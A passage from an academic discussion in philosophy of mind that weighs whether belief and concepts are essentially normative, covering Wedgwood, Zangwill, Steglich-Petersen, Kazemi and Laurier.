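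The claim that only rational dispositions count is more controversial. Suppose Ann uses "and" sensibly in most of her thinking, but thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Holists about concepts think that all of Ann's dispositions help to fix which concept she has, including the one behind her mistake about Linda. Wedgwood thinks that this disposition contributes nothing. He begins with the modest points that it would be implausible to credit someone with a concept if she had no disposition to use it rationally, and that someone with no irrational dispositions could still have the concept.

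In *The Unruly Mind*, a thesis against normative accounts of belief, Schnurr (2017) quotes Wedgwood's defence of the second point. Wedgwood imagines a perfectly rational being trying to describe your thoughts. To do so accurately, and to diagnose the confusions in them, she needs to share your concepts. But she has no irrational dispositions, so she must have those concepts in virtue of her rational dispositions.

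This shows that a person can have a concept without irrational dispositions, but such dispositions may still be part of what someone's having the concept consists in. Wedgwood therefore relies on a further idea, that having a concept is "a cognitive power or ability". Nobody would explain a woman's ability to swim by citing her tendency to swallow water. If having a concept is also an ability, it would be odd for it to consist partly in a tendency to misuse the concept.

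Schnurr raises a different objection, that some dispositions might be neither rational nor irrational. The perfectly rational being's concepts could then come from these neutral dispositions instead of rational ones. She imagines a creature that can have only one attitude at a time. It can't contradict itself or draw conclusions, so it seems to be neither rational nor irrational. But if its attitudes feel like beliefs and guide its behaviour as beliefs do, she thinks they should count as beliefs. Wedgwood could reply that the creature can still respond well or badly to what it perceives. If it sees food and comes to believe that there is food, that looks like a rational response, even if it can't compare this belief with any other. So the creature is not a clear counterexample, but Schnurr is right that the argument needs a reason to exclude neutral dispositions. Cohen reports another doubt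 from Rey, who has a rival account of what it takes to have a concept. Rey suggests that our strong intuitions about which inferences a concept requires may show only that we are very used to making them.

### Modus ponens and its defeaters

Wedgwood thinks it plausible that anyone who has the concept "if" is disposed to accept certain inferences by modus ponens. In Ann's case, the relevant disposition would lead her from her two beliefs to the conclusion that the library is shut. The simplest way to describe it is as follows:

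- Whenever Ann believes p and believes that if p then q, she tends to infer q.

This description contains no normative words, but Wedgwood denies that the disposition it describes is a rational one. Suppose Ann looks at her newspaper and sees that today is Saturday. She ought now to give up the belief that it is Sunday. If she had only the simple disposition, she would tend to conclude that the library was shut for as long as she had that belief, whatever the newspaper said. Or suppose that a notice on the library's door announces new Sunday opening hours. Then she ought to give up the conditional instead. Wedgwood also mentions a case in which a large number of experts testify against the inference itself. All of these are defeating conditions, and a rational thinker is sensitive to them. A better description of the disposition would therefore be:

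- Whenever Ann believes p and believes that if p then q, and no defeating condition is present, she tends to infer q.

The added clause avoids the problem that such cases caused for the narrow-scope requirement. But on McPherson's account of the argument, a defeating condition is one that entails that Ann ought to abandon one of her premises instead of drawing the conclusion. If "defeating condition" means this, the clause also introduces a norm, because the description of Ann's disposition now contains an "ought".

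An obvious reply is to replace the phrase with a list. Ann tends to infer q unless she sees a newspaper with a different date, or remembers that yesterday was Friday, or reads a notice about opening hours, and so on. Each item describes something she might see, remember or believe, with no mention of what she ought to do about it. If the list were long enough, she would behave exactly as if she were sensitive to defeating conditions as such.

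Wedgwood grants that someone could have a collection of separate dispositions with this effect. But if they are separate, it could be a fluke that she has them all. She responds to newspapers because of one disposition and to notices because of another, and nothing about her explains why the collection includes all the considerations that ought to stop her and no others. He suggests that reasoning from such a lucky collection of dispositions may not be rational thinking.

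This view has some merit. A boy who has memorised the multiplication tables up to twelve times twelve gives the same answers to the questions in them as a boy who can multiply, but only the second boy has a general ability that explains why all his answers are right. Similarly, if Ann has a single ability to notice when her premises are doubtful, the list leaves out what its items have in common.

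But the comparison also shows a gap in Wedgwood's argument. The second boy's ability has a unity that the first boy's memory lacks, and we can explain that unity without using an "ought", by saying what it is to multiply two numbers. Perhaps we can do the same for Ann. The newspaper and the notice both make it less probable, given everything else she believes, that her premises are true, and a tendency to respond to changes in probability would be a single disposition. Wedgwood might answer that "probable" here just means "worthy of belief", in which case the explanation still relies on a norm. Whether it means that is a large question, which the fluke argument does not settle.

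Separate dispositions don't have to be a coincidence either. Ann may have acquired them all in the same way, by being caught out when she ignored dates and notices and then learning to pay attention to them. So the argument supports the claim that a rational thinker's responses to defeaters have a common explanation, but not the claim that this explanation has to be normative.

### How an irrational person can have a rational disposition

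A disposition does not always manifest, and McPherson gives two examples to explain how this helps Wedgwood. A man disposed to wear green may leave his green paisley shirt in the wardrobe because his disposition to avoid paisley overrides his disposition to wear green. Or someone may pack a vase so well that it would survive a fall. The packing masks the vase's fragility without removing it.

A person can have a rational disposition and still reason badly, because something masks it or another disposition competes with it. If Ann is very tired, her tiredness may mask her disposition to put her two thoughts together. The students in Wason's experiment may have been disposed to reason correctly about the rule, but also disposed to pick the card with the circle that the rule mentioned first. Wedgwood treats the rational dispositions as laws that hold other things being equal, so a person who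 reasons badly is not a counterexample to them, just as a wrapped vase that survives a fall is not a counterexample to the fragility of china. He leaves it to psychologists to find the mechanisms that realise these dispositions in human beings. He thinks philosophers can work out what the dispositions are by reflecting on what it takes to have a thought.

This deals with the experiments better than requiring people to be mostly rational does, because nobody has to count their successes and failures. But it risks making the view too easy to defend. If any amount of bad reasoning could be due to interference, no evidence would ever show that a person lacked the disposition. With the vase, we can take off the packing and see what happens. The nearest equivalent for reasoning is to give people a problem in better conditions. The version of Wason's task with stamped envelopes may have done this,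 and people's success with it suggests that something about the abstract version had interfered. However, some of Wason's subjects defended their choice even after they had seen it fail, which should count as evidence that they lacked the disposition if anything could.

Wedgwood also allows that a person's dispositions only have to approximate the rational pattern, since surely nobody is perfectly disposed to use every concept they have. This raises a question Cherniak also faced, how close the approximation has to be. The question is less pressing for Wedgwood, because he wants to say which dispositions matter and can leave the boundary vague, but it becomes important when someone's dispositions are closer to the pattern for a different concept.

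### Aphrodite and Athena

If rational dispositions determine which concepts a person has, having the right disposition should be both sufficient and necessary for having a concept. McPherson gives a counterexample to each claim, both involving the concept "or". On Wedgwood's account, the essential disposition for this concept is to accept "p or q" whenever one accepts p, and whenever one accepts q, as long as that acceptance is not itself irrational. For example, a person who thinks that it is raining should accept that it is raining or snowing.

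Aphrodite has this disposition, which works partly by bringing the word "or" to mind, but she never exercises it. She has so many competing and masking dispositions that she uses "or" almost as other people use "and". In another version, her use of the word shows no interesting pattern. McPherson thinks that on at least some ways of filling in the details, Aphrodite plainly lacks the concept "or". Holists can agree, because they take her other dispositions into account.

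Wedgwood could try to exclude Aphrodite by requiring that the disposition show itself under normal conditions. That seems sensible, but it weakens the claim that irrational dispositions play no part. Whether she has the concept would then depend on how strong her other dispositions are, including the irrational ones, which could prevent her from having the concept even though they would not help to give it to her.

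Athena is the harder case. She used "or" normally until a persuasive logician convinced her that people are too free with it. She still reasons from "p or q" in the usual way, but she now thinks she may infer "p or q" only if she accepts both p and q. When she thinks it is raining, for example, she will not conclude that it is raining or snowing unless she also thinks it is snowing. With practice she loses her old dispositions altogether, and she defends her new practice with clever but fallacious arguments. It seems clear that Athena still has the concept "or" and has a silly theory about it. Otherwise she and her critics would be talking about different things rather than disagreeing. Yet she lacks the disposition Wedgwood considers essential.

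McPherson considers two replies. The first is that Athena has the concept because she intends to follow the experts in her community, as many of us do with "elm" when we cannot tell an elm from a beech. But Athena defers to no one about "or", and insists that only an argument she finds convincing will change her mind. The second reply is that her use of "or" comes close enough to the rational pattern. But it comes closer to the pattern for "and", and she does not mean "and" by "or".

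Wedgwood replies that thinkers who reject a law of logic typically keep a general disposition to make rational inferences and depart from it only locally, under the influence of a theory. This reply works well for some real logicians. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, discusses the American presidential election of 1980, when polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, far ahead of the Democrat, Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan it would be Anderson. It was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter was ahead of Anderson. McGee's doubts concern conditionals that contain another conditional. Someone who shared them could still be as ready as anyone else to conclude that the library is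 shut.

McPherson describes Athena as having lost the general disposition, so her departure is not local in this way. Wedgwood could dispute the description and say that Athena's theory only masks the disposition. Perhaps she would go back to her old habits if she stopped believing the logician, but that might show only that she would get the disposition back. Wedgwood also can't easily appeal to masking without making the problem with Aphrodite worse, because the more willing we are to suppose that Athena has a disposition that never shows itself, the harder it is to deny that Aphrodite has the concept too.

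McPherson's own explanation is that irrational dispositions can help give someone a concept if those dispositions are intelligible in the right way, which may depend on their history. He contrasts Athena with Ares, who decides one day to use "or" by similarly irrational rules. Ares seems to be trying to introduce a new and incoherent concept, because no mistaken argument connects his use of the word with everyone else's. Athena's dispositions are more like a disability than an ability, but she otherwise has many mental abilities.

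Wedgwood's choice of rule is also puzzling, because it covers when to accept "p or q" but not what to infer from it. The logician Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", which one may introduce in the same way as "or" and draw inferences from in the same way as "and". From "it is raining" one may infer "it is raining tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that one may infer that the moon is made of cheese. McPherson notes that a person who used "or" like this seems to have the concept by Wedgwood's rule, although Athena does not. Adding a rule about what to infer from "p or q" would exclude the tonk-user, but Athena would still lack the disposition to introduce "or" correctly.

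McPherson points out that Athena's case does not refute the idea that norms define the concept "or". It may be part of the concept that accepting "p or q" is rational for anyone who reasonably accepts p. Athena would then be subject to that norm and would be breaking it, which is how we would naturally describe her. Her case does count against the claim that having the concept requires a disposition to conform to the norm.

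### Creatures that overlook defeaters

Schnurr asks whether believers need to be sensitive to defeaters at all. She imagines a creature called Defins, who forms and revises her attitudes much as we do, except that she ignores evidence that her reasons for her conclusions are unreliable. She still responds to evidence against the conclusions themselves. When something looks red to Defins, she takes it to be red, and if it looks blue when she picks it up, she changes her mind. But knowing that she is in a room full of red light makes no difference to her. Similarly, she will believe someone she knows to lie occasionally, but not someone she knows to lie all the time.

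If belief requires rational dispositions, and rational dispositions must be sensitive to defeaters, then Defins seems to have no beliefs, which Schnurr finds implausible. Worse, if every disposition is either rational or irrational, then all of Defins's dispositions are irrational, and she is in the same category as a system that responds to "p and q" by concluding that p is false.

Real animals may be like Defins. A rabbit that smells a fox may believe that a fox is nearby, and drop the belief when it sees that there isn't one. But it may have no tendency to reflect that it is tired and that its sense of smell is therefore less accurate than usual. Schnurr raises similar concerns about young children and machines. She admits that philosophers disagree about whether animals have beliefs, so the rabbit example would not convince everyone. Still, excluding the rabbit for failing to reflect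 on its own sense of smell would set a very high standard for belief.

Wedgwood's allowance for approximation helps him more here than it does with Athena. If something looks blue in your hand, you ought to give up your earlier belief about its colour, so changing your mind is a response to a defeating condition. Defins is therefore sensitive to some defeaters and not to others, and Wedgwood could say that she comes close enough to the rational pattern to be a believer. But this makes it less clear why her dispositions need a normative description. "She believes that things are red when they look red, and stops when they look blue" seems to describe one of them adequately. Wedgwood would have to say that we count it as a disposition to form beliefs only because it resembles an ideal, and his remarks about defeaters do not establish this.

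Schnurr also questions whether sensitivity to defeaters belongs to individual dispositions. Suppose you see an object that looks red and know that a red lamp is shining on it. On Wedgwood's account, your disposition to believe what you see has an exception for defeaters, so it is not triggered here. Schnurr thinks that you have a simple disposition to believe what you see and another to suspend judgement when you have reason to distrust your eyes. Both are triggered, and the second overrides the first. She says that this fits our experience better, because we feel inclined to believe that the object is red and have to resist that inclination. Similarly, we still feel inclined to draw a conclusion by modus ponens when experts reject it.

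These feelings are weak evidence, since the object still looks red, and that might explain the pull without any inclination to believe that it is red. Schnurr's picture has another advantage, however, if rational requirements are only pro tanto, as Zangwill thinks. Ann's simple disposition to infer q could then be rational as far as it goes, without an exception for the newspaper, because a different disposition would handle that case. But this only moves the norm from one disposition to another, since Schnurr describes the disposition to suspend judgement as a response to reasons not to trust one's eyes, and "reason" is a normative word. Her objection succeeds only if a creature could have beliefs without the disposition to suspend judgement, which is why Defins matters more than the red lamp.

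### Whether the normative words can drop out

Wedgwood concedes that it may be possible in principle to specify every rational disposition in purely intentional terms. Such a description of Ann's disposition would be very complicated, because it would have to cover every defeater without calling any of them a defeater. But if it exists, the claim that nobody can specify the disposition without normative terms is false. Wedgwood says that the concession would not "trivialize" his thesis. McPherson finds this hard to interpret, and his best guess is that Wedgwood is thinking of his dispute with the holists. Even a purely intentional description would pick out only some of Ann's dispositions as the ones that give her the concept, and holists deny that anyone can make such a selection.

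That may be so, but it does not protect the claim that the intentional and the normative are interdependent. McPherson points out that, even with this concession, being rational may just be having these complicated dispositions. We could then explain norms of rationality by describing attitudes, without having to explain attitudes by describing norms.

Wedgwood's view of essence gives him a possible defence. He says that one property reduces to another only if, necessarily, whatever has one has the other, this follows from the essence of the property being reduced, and the account of that property's nature does not mention the property itself. A huge list of exceptions might fit Ann's disposition in every possible case without being an account of what the disposition is, just as Socrates necessarily belongs to the set containing only him, though belonging to it is not part of what he is.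 On this interpretation, Wedgwood could accept that the list exists but deny that it defines the disposition. He would then need to show that what the items on the list have in common is normative, and his only argument for that is the one about flukes.

A reduction of rationality to attitudes would not threaten Wedgwood's larger project, which is to show that neither norms nor attitudes reduce to anything physical. He needs a separate argument about intentional properties to show this, but the one he gives is about pain. Pain could in principle have one physical basis in humans and another in Martians, so it does not seem to be identical with either. McPherson replies that pain might be the property of having either the human basis, the Martian one, or any other possible one, and Wedgwood does not explain why his stricter conditions would rule this out. It is also unclear how far a conclusion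 about pain would apply to belief.

A naturalist does not have to avoid norms in defining attitudes, either. Díaz León (2016), in *Norms of Judgement, Naturalism, and Normativism about Content*, argues against Papineau that an account of content can be naturalist even if norms are part of the analysis. So Wedgwood's account of belief may not depend on his rejection of physical reductions. But his constitutive reading does require that the norms appear in the best statement of what belief is, and he has not shown that they must.

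Even if he had, we would still need to ask what followed for Ann. Laurier distinguishes between statements with normative force, which can't be true unless someone is obliged or permitted to do something or has a reason to do it, and statements that merely have a normative subject-matter. "Ann ought to return the book" has normative force, but "If Ann ought to return the book, the library will send her a reminder" has only a normative subject-matter, although it contains the same "ought". Laurier thinks that having a normative subject-matter is enough to make attributions of belief normative. In that sense, it is normative to say that Ann is disposed to reason rationally. But being disposed to do what is rational is not the same as being obliged to do it. If Ann ought to conclude that the library is shut or change one of her other beliefs, something has to explain why, and a description of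 her dispositions doesn't, even if it uses the word "rational".

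## Zangwill: norms that follow from the nature of belief

On Zangwill's view, Ann ought to change her mind simply because of what she believes. This requirement applies to her even if she isn't mostly rational and has no tendency to meet it.

Zangwill's general thesis, which he calls Normative Essentialism, is that an attitude's normative properties are essential to its being the attitude it is. For example, a perceptual experience as of a dagger makes it rational to believe that there is a dagger, and a desire to visit the library makes it rational to intend to visit it. A state that did nothing to make the belief about the dagger rational would not be a perceptual experience as of a dagger, however vivid it was.

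The properties he has in mind are requirements, or perhaps permissions, to have some attitudes given that one has others. They are therefore horizontal norms, and other considerations can outweigh them. Zangwill thinks that all rational norms are horizontal, but even if some are not, his thesis concerns only those that are. Strictly speaking, the requirements apply to people, not to attitudes. Anyone who has Ann's belief that today is Sunday is subject to certain requirements in virtue of having it, and this is essential to the belief.

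People can't believe things at will, and some philosophers object that nobody can be obliged to believe what she can't choose to believe. Zangwill replies that we criticise many emotions as irrational or immoral, although we can't control them at will either.

Imagining is a harder case for him. If you merely imagine a dagger, it would be irrational to conclude that there is one. This distinguishes imagining from seeing, but presumably other attitudes also fail to support the conclusion, so it can't be all that makes a state an imagining. Zangwill suggests that supposing something also has a positive role in reasoning. If you suppose that today is Sunday, and your other beliefs then lead you to conclude that the library is shut, it becomes rational to believe that if today is Sunday, the library is shut. A supposition would then have normative properties that depend on your other attitudes.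 This may not be enough to distinguish every kind of attitude, but Zangwill only needs some attitudes to have distinctive normative properties.

### Why Zangwill gave up the strong form

In 1998 Zangwill defended what he now calls Strong Normative Essentialism, the view that having an attitude just is being subject to certain rational norms. By 2005 he had replaced it with the weak form, on which an attitude's nature explains why the person who has it is subject to those norms.

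He changed his mind because of how we explain requirements. If someone asks why Ann ought either to conclude that the library is shut or to give up one of her premises, the obvious answer is that she believes the premises. But if having those beliefs just is being under the requirements, this answer amounts to saying that she is under the requirements because she is under them. The weak form avoids this circularity by treating her beliefs as distinct from the requirements.

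Someone who holds the strong form might reply that we often explain a duty by mentioning a status that consists of duties. For example, a man ought to pay rent because he is a tenant, and being a tenant is largely a matter of having certain rights and duties, including the duty to pay rent. The explanation is still informative, because we learn from it which set of duties this one belongs to. Perhaps "because she believes that it is Sunday" similarly identifies the larger set to which one of the requirements on Ann belongs.

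However, the man has the whole set of duties because he signed a lease. If we ask why Ann is subject to all the requirements that go with believing that it is Sunday, the natural answer is still that she believes it. So the comparison makes the strong form less odd but doesn't remove the difficulty. Zangwill presents the difficulty as a presumption against the strong form, not a refutation. He calls that form revisionary and says that realists about attitudes should prefer the weak form if nothing else counts against it.

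The change also affects what a physicalist has to explain. On the strong form, physical states would have to realise rational requirements directly, whereas on the weak form they have to realise the nature of the attitude, which then gives rise to the requirements. A dualist can agree that the attitude's nature gives rise to the requirements and hold that this nature is realised in a soul. Zangwill's statement of the weak form is therefore neutral about what that nature is. This makes the view easier to accept, but until someone describes the nature of belief, it is hard to see why it should generate these requirements and not others. A functionalist could even say that the nature of belief is a causal role, and claim that whatever plays this role brings requirements with it by its nature.

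### Whether the weak form is constitutive

Philosophers on the two sides of the debate classify Zangwill differently. Steglich-Petersen, in *Against essential mental normativity again*, lists him among the most prominent defenders of the view that attitudes are essentially normative, and criticizes him for it. Kazemi (2020), in *Propositional Attitudes as Commitments*, groups him with Steglich-Petersen, because both deny that norms constitute attitudes.

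Kazemi is right that the weak form is not a version of the constitutive reading. A full list of what is essential to belief would include the norms, but a definition of belief could leave them out.

The weak form is harder to separate from a merely evaluative reading on which norms of good reasoning necessarily apply to every believer. Someone who holds that reading will agree with Zangwill about what Ann believes, what she ought to do, and what would be true of her in any other possible situation. They disagree only about where the requirement comes from. Zangwill mentions the possibility that norms are necessary to attitudes without being essential to them, but only in a footnote.

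So the weak form is a third position. It needs a link between belief and norms that comes from belief itself but does not make the norms part of belief's definition. Steglich-Petersen's objections challenge this link.

### Two arguments from non-normative support

Both arguments use a principle that Zangwill named and defends, the Because Constraint. It says that anyone who makes a normative judgement must be prepared to support it with a non-normative one, at least if challenged. If someone says that a car is terrible, for example, you can ask what makes it terrible, and they might mention its brakes or its fuel consumption. If they said that nothing made it terrible, and that it just was, you would suspect that they didn't understand the word.

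Zangwill explains in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties* that the person doesn't need a general theory. Someone can think it wrong to cut up one person to save five without knowing whether this is because of people's rights, the consequences, or something else. The principle also applies outside morality. If a car is illegally parked, something about where and when its owner left it must make the parking illegal.

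The Because Constraint is different from supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ in their normative properties unless they also differ in some non-normative way. Supervenience implies that an exact copy of a good car is also good, but not that anything makes either car good.

Steglich-Petersen first published his two arguments in 2008 and later revised them. His first argument runs as follows:

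1. Anyone who makes a normative judgement must be prepared to support it with a non-normative judgement about what makes it true.
2. So if attributing an attitude to someone is a normative judgement, anyone who does it must be prepared to give support of this kind.
3. Nobody has to be prepared to give support of this kind when attributing an attitude.
4. So attributing an attitude is not a normative judgement.

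This counts against any version of Normative Essentialism on which we know a priori (without relying on observation) that having an attitude includes being subject to norms. On such a version, to say that Ann believes something is partly to say that certain norms apply to her.

The third premise is consistent with our having to be able to defend our claims about what people believe, since we can defend them with evidence, which Steglich-Petersen distinguishes from what makes a judgement true. A footprint on a beach is evidence that someone walked there, but nobody walked there in virtue of the footprint. Similarly, if Ann tells you it is Sunday, her remark is evidence that she believes it, but unless behaviourism is true, the remark doesn't make it the case that she has the belief. A car's efficient engine, by contrast, is part of what makes it a good car.

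You could also attribute the belief to Ann without a view about what makes it true that she has it. Millions of people think that the mind can survive the destruction of the body, and some think that mind is the most basic thing in the universe. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to misunderstand what a belief is.

Zangwill had considered a similar problem. One answer, which he adapts from Hilary Putnam, is that we know a priori that attitudes depend on something, but not whether that something is brain tissue, soul-stuff or green cheese. He finds this unsatisfactory because the concept of an attitude doesn't seem to rule out that minds depend on nothing.

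The second argument concerns judgements about rationality:

1. Anyone who makes a normative judgement must be prepared to support it with a non-normative one.
2. Judgements about whether people are rational are normative.
3. Attributions of attitudes are sometimes all the support that such a judgement needs.
4. So attributions of attitudes are not normative judgements.

If you say that Ann is irrational and someone asks why, you can answer that she believes two things that contradict each other, without adding anything about her brain. If saying what she believes were itself a normative judgement, you would have replaced one normative judgement with others, and your listener could still demand non-normative support.

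Neither argument is conclusive, because both depend on our sense of when an explanation is complete. People often accept an explanation that ends in a clearly normative judgement. If you say that you ought to leave now because you ought to be on time, few people will ask for more, but there is more to say. Steglich-Petersen needs the stronger claim that when we explain Ann's irrationality by her beliefs, nothing further is required even in principle. Our tolerance of dualists supports this claim. But the same evidence supports the first argument, so the second adds less than it appears to.

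### Deducing a requirement from a belief

Zangwill allows that the first argument may succeed against the strong form, if that form is supposed to be a conceptual truth. He thinks the weak form escapes both arguments. If the nature of belief is non-normative, "Ann believes that it is Sunday" is not a normative judgement, so it does not need the special kind of support and can give such support to the judgement that Ann is irrational. Zangwill is surprised to see the second argument used against the weak form, because he designed that form to respect the way requirements depend on attitudes.

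Steglich-Petersen responds with a dilemma about how we know that the requirements follow from the attitudes. If we know it only from experience, as we know that water is H2O, then someone could fully understand what it is to believe something and still reasonably deny that having contradictory beliefs violates any requirement. Steglich-Petersen thinks the requirement not to have contradictory beliefs could then hardly be a rational one. If instead anyone who understands the concept of belief can know a priori that the requirements follow, then we can deduce a normative judgement from a non-normative one, which Hume's law forbids.

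The first half of the dilemma is open to doubt, because a requirement may apply to someone who reasonably doubts it. If every logician Ann trusted told her that modus ponens was invalid, she might reasonably doubt that she had to draw the conclusion about the library, but perhaps she would still have to draw it. Zangwill doesn't use this reply, and accepts that the dependence is probably a priori.

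The second half also has a gap. Zangwill points out that not all a priori knowledge comes from understanding concepts, and gives our knowledge that we exist as an example. If we knew a priori, but not from understanding concepts, that believers are subject to certain requirements, we would have to add this as a premise to deduce anything about what Ann ought to do. The premise would be normative, so the deduction would comply with Hume's law.

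This depends on what the law forbids. Laurier notes that on some accounts of entailment, one judgement entails another whenever it is impossible for the first to be true and the second false. On these accounts, any necessary connection between beliefs and requirements would violate Hume's law, however we came to know about it. The weak form would then violate the law, but so would a merely evaluative reading on which norms of reasoning necessarily apply to every believer. Laurier says that when people try to settle whether attitudes are normative by asking what attributions of them entail, they assume that there are no such connections. He admits that this assumption may be false, and he thinks the whole dispute is pointless if it is.

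Zangwill assumes for the sake of argument that the link is conceptual, and gives up Hume's law for rationality while keeping it for morality. He offers three kinds of inference, which we can apply to Ann:

- Ann is angry with the librarian, but does not believe that the librarian has done anything wrong to her. So Ann is irrational.
- Ann wills an end, which is to return her books today, and believes that taking the bus is a means to it. So, other things being equal, she rationally ought to will to take the bus.
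- Ann has a perceptual experience as of a bus. So, other things being equal, it would be rational for her to believe that there is a bus.

The first inference is invalid, because Ann may be angry with the librarian for being rude to a child. Zangwill could repair it by adding that Ann doesn't believe the librarian has wronged anyone else.

The phrase "other things being equal" causes more trouble in the other two. If it means "unless there is something that makes it the case that she ought not to", it adds a normative premise, just as "defeating condition" did in Wedgwood's description of a rational disposition. The inference would then not be an exception to Hume's law. Zangwill can avoid this by weakening the conclusion to the claim that Ann's experience makes the belief rational to some extent.

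But an experience must then always make the corresponding belief rational to some extent. Suppose Ann knows that she has taken a drug that makes her see buses everywhere. Some philosophers would say that her experience gives her no reason at all to believe that there is a bus. In his later paper on moral dependence, Zangwill argues that the facts that make an act wrong don't guarantee that it is wrong, because countless possible defeaters must also be absent, and he accepts a parallel claim in epistemology. If Ann's experience doesn't guarantee that her belief is rational to some extent, we can't deduce from the experience alone that it is. To keep the deduction, Zangwill has to insist, as he does about the dagger, that an experience still gives a belief some support when we know that it is a hallucination.

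Another complication is that the inference about the bus starts from two attitudes. Laurier discusses a similar example, in which Socrates believes that the dishes are dirty and wants them to be clean, and so has some reason to clean them. He argues that this can't show that attributing the belief and attributing the desire are both normative judgements, because the inference needs only one of them to be normative. Zangwill doesn't claim that they are normative judgements, but he does have to explain how a requirement that depends on two attitudes can come from the nature of each. He can use his suggestion about supposition to do this. It may be part of the nature of Ann's belief that it is Sunday that, if she also believes that the library is shut on Sundays, she is required to conclude that it is shut or revise one of her beliefs.

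### Whether the conclusions are normative

Steglich-Petersen has doubts about Zangwill's inferences but grants that they are valid. He points out that they would not threaten Hume's law if "rational" and "irrational" were not normative words. Calling Ann irrational might then only describe how her attitudes are related.

In earlier work he proposed that belief aims at truth, and that rational requirements are statements about how to achieve this aim. On this account, "Ann ought to revise her beliefs" resembles "the dough ought to rest for an hour", which is about how to make good bread and doesn't imply that you have a duty to bake. Such statements can follow from ordinary facts.

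He gives three reasons for preferring this explanation to Zangwill's. First, some philosophers deny that we have reason to be rational, so Zangwill can't assume that judgements about rationality are normative. Second, the standard arguments for Hume's law don't distinguish morality from rationality. R. M. Hare, for example, argued that no imperative follows from premises that don't include one, which is as true of "draw the conclusion!" as of "keep your promise!" Third, if judgements about rationality follow from non-normative judgements and no other normative judgements do, this is a reason to doubt that they are normative. Similarly, if all the ravens we have examined are black and we find a bird that looks like a raven but isn't black, we should check whether it is a raven before giving up the law that ravens are black.

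Zangwill says that, as he uses the words, where there is a norm there is an "ought". This makes his position clear, but it can't settle whether the "ought" is more than the baker's. He needs to explain why rationality is an exception to Hume's law. His view suggests that it is an exception because attitudes, unlike acts such as killing, generate norms by their nature, but this is the claim in dispute.

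The comparison with ravens is weaker. If a law about ravens is based on birds from one island, an exception on the mainland is less surprising. Similarly, if most of the support for Hume's law comes from examples about morality, those examples may be weak evidence about rationality. Hare's more general argument is better evidence, though a defender of Zangwill could deny that a judgement about what is rational implies any imperative.

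Steglich-Petersen's second argument relied on the premise that judgements about rationality are normative, which he is now prepared to deny. He can do so consistently because he thinks Normative Essentialism fails either way. If such judgements are normative, he can still use the argument and Hume's law. If they are not, then being subject to rational requirements is not a normative property, and Zangwill hasn't shown that belief brings anything normative with it. Steglich-Petersen claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, and he has done so. Zangwill needs an independent reason to think that Ann's irrationality is a failure to do what she ought to do.

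### Beliefs as commitments

Zangwill and Steglich-Petersen agree that whatever explains a rational requirement must ultimately be non-normative. Kazemi argues that promises show otherwise. If you promise to meet a friend, you ought to meet her because you have committed yourself to it, not the other way around. The commitment therefore differs from the obligation it explains, but it is plainly normative.

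Kazemi suggests that attitudes are commitments too, following Robert Brandom, who proposed replacing talk of beliefs with talk of commitments. If Ann believes that a book is red, she is committed to its being coloured and to defending her belief if challenged. Her beliefs about Sunday and the library would then explain why she ought to draw the conclusion or revise them, even though the beliefs would themselves be normative. Unlike promises, beliefs usually aren't voluntary, but Kazemi replies that the believer is responsible for how she maintains a belief, not for having formed it.

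This is a good answer to the objection that made Zangwill give up the strong form. It shows that the nature of belief could be normative without being identical to the requirements it explains. It gives the constitutive reading another way to make sense of "because", though it doesn't save the strong form, which treats the two as identical.

Kazemi's answer to the Because Constraint is less convincing. Kazemi denies that signing a contract is a non-normative fact that makes someone committed to its terms, on the grounds that signing is already undertaking a commitment and, without this normative aspect, is only putting ink on paper. Kazemi also sees no incoherence in two situations being alike in every non-normative way and still containing different commitments. But if two women had identical brains, made identical marks on identical documents, and lived among people who behaved identically,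 it would be baffling for one to have signed a lease and the other not. If commitments do need a non-normative basis, Steglich-Petersen can use his first argument again, because attributing a belief to someone doesn't seem to require such a basis.

Kazemi says that only rational beings who can bind themselves can have such commitments, which would seem to leave out a rabbit that smells a fox. Zangwill's weak form doesn't have this consequence, since he doesn't think that believers have to bind themselves to anything.

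### Norms in the concept of belief

Laurier also thinks that attributions of attitudes are normative judgements, but he doesn't claim that attitudes have a normative essence. On his view, the concept of belief is normative, but the property it designates need not be. Suppose the council has ruled that front doors ought to be green. You can't understand the phrase "the colour that the council says front doors ought to be" without understanding "ought", but the phrase designates green, which isn't a normative property.

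Laurier (2011), in *Intentional Normativism Meets Normative Supervenience and the Because Constraint*, defends this position against four objections that assume the normative supervenes on the non-normative. By separating the concept from the property, he avoids several problems about how normative properties could depend on non-normative ones. But this separation doesn't answer Steglich-Petersen's two arguments, which are about judgements. If the concept of belief makes attributions of belief normative, the Because Constraint should apply to those attributions whatever the property is like.

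Laurier grants that the constraint may be true, but argues that attributions of attitudes could satisfy it. We often support one attribution with another, as when we say that Ann believes it is Sunday because she believes that it is Sunday and raining. Laurier points out that normative judgements can support one another too. For example, you ought to open the window because you ought to let in fresh air. Steglich-Petersen replies that one normative judgement never completely supports another, since someone can always ask why you ought to let in fresh air, and eventually you must give a non-normative answer, such as that people can hardly breathe. If one attribution of an attitude can ever completely support another, then such attributions differ from normative judgements.

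Laurier's other criticism, of the second argument, was more successful. The argument originally had the premise that attributions of attitudes can support judgements about rationality. If "support" meant non-normative support, the premise assumed the conclusion, and if it meant support of any kind, the conclusion didn't follow. Steglich-Petersen agreed and changed the premise to say that such attributions are sometimes sufficient for those judgements.

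Laurier's distinction between normative force and normative subject-matter gives him a better reply. Someone might claim that if Ann ought to return the book, the library will send her a reminder. They would defend this claim by describing how the library sends out reminders. They wouldn't have to say why Ann ought to return the book, because they haven't said that she ought to. So the Because Constraint seems to apply only to judgements with normative force. If attributions of belief have only a normative subject-matter, Steglich-Petersen's first argument doesn't apply to them.

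The same may be true of the second argument. Ann owes the library a fine under its rules, because the rules say that borrowers ought to return books within a month and she has kept hers for two. This explanation seems complete, although it contains the word "ought". So a judgement with a normative subject-matter can apparently be all the support a normative judgement needs. Wedgwood could also use this reply, but it leaves Laurier with the same problem Wedgwood already had of explaining why Ann is under any requirement at all.

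### Where this leaves the "because"

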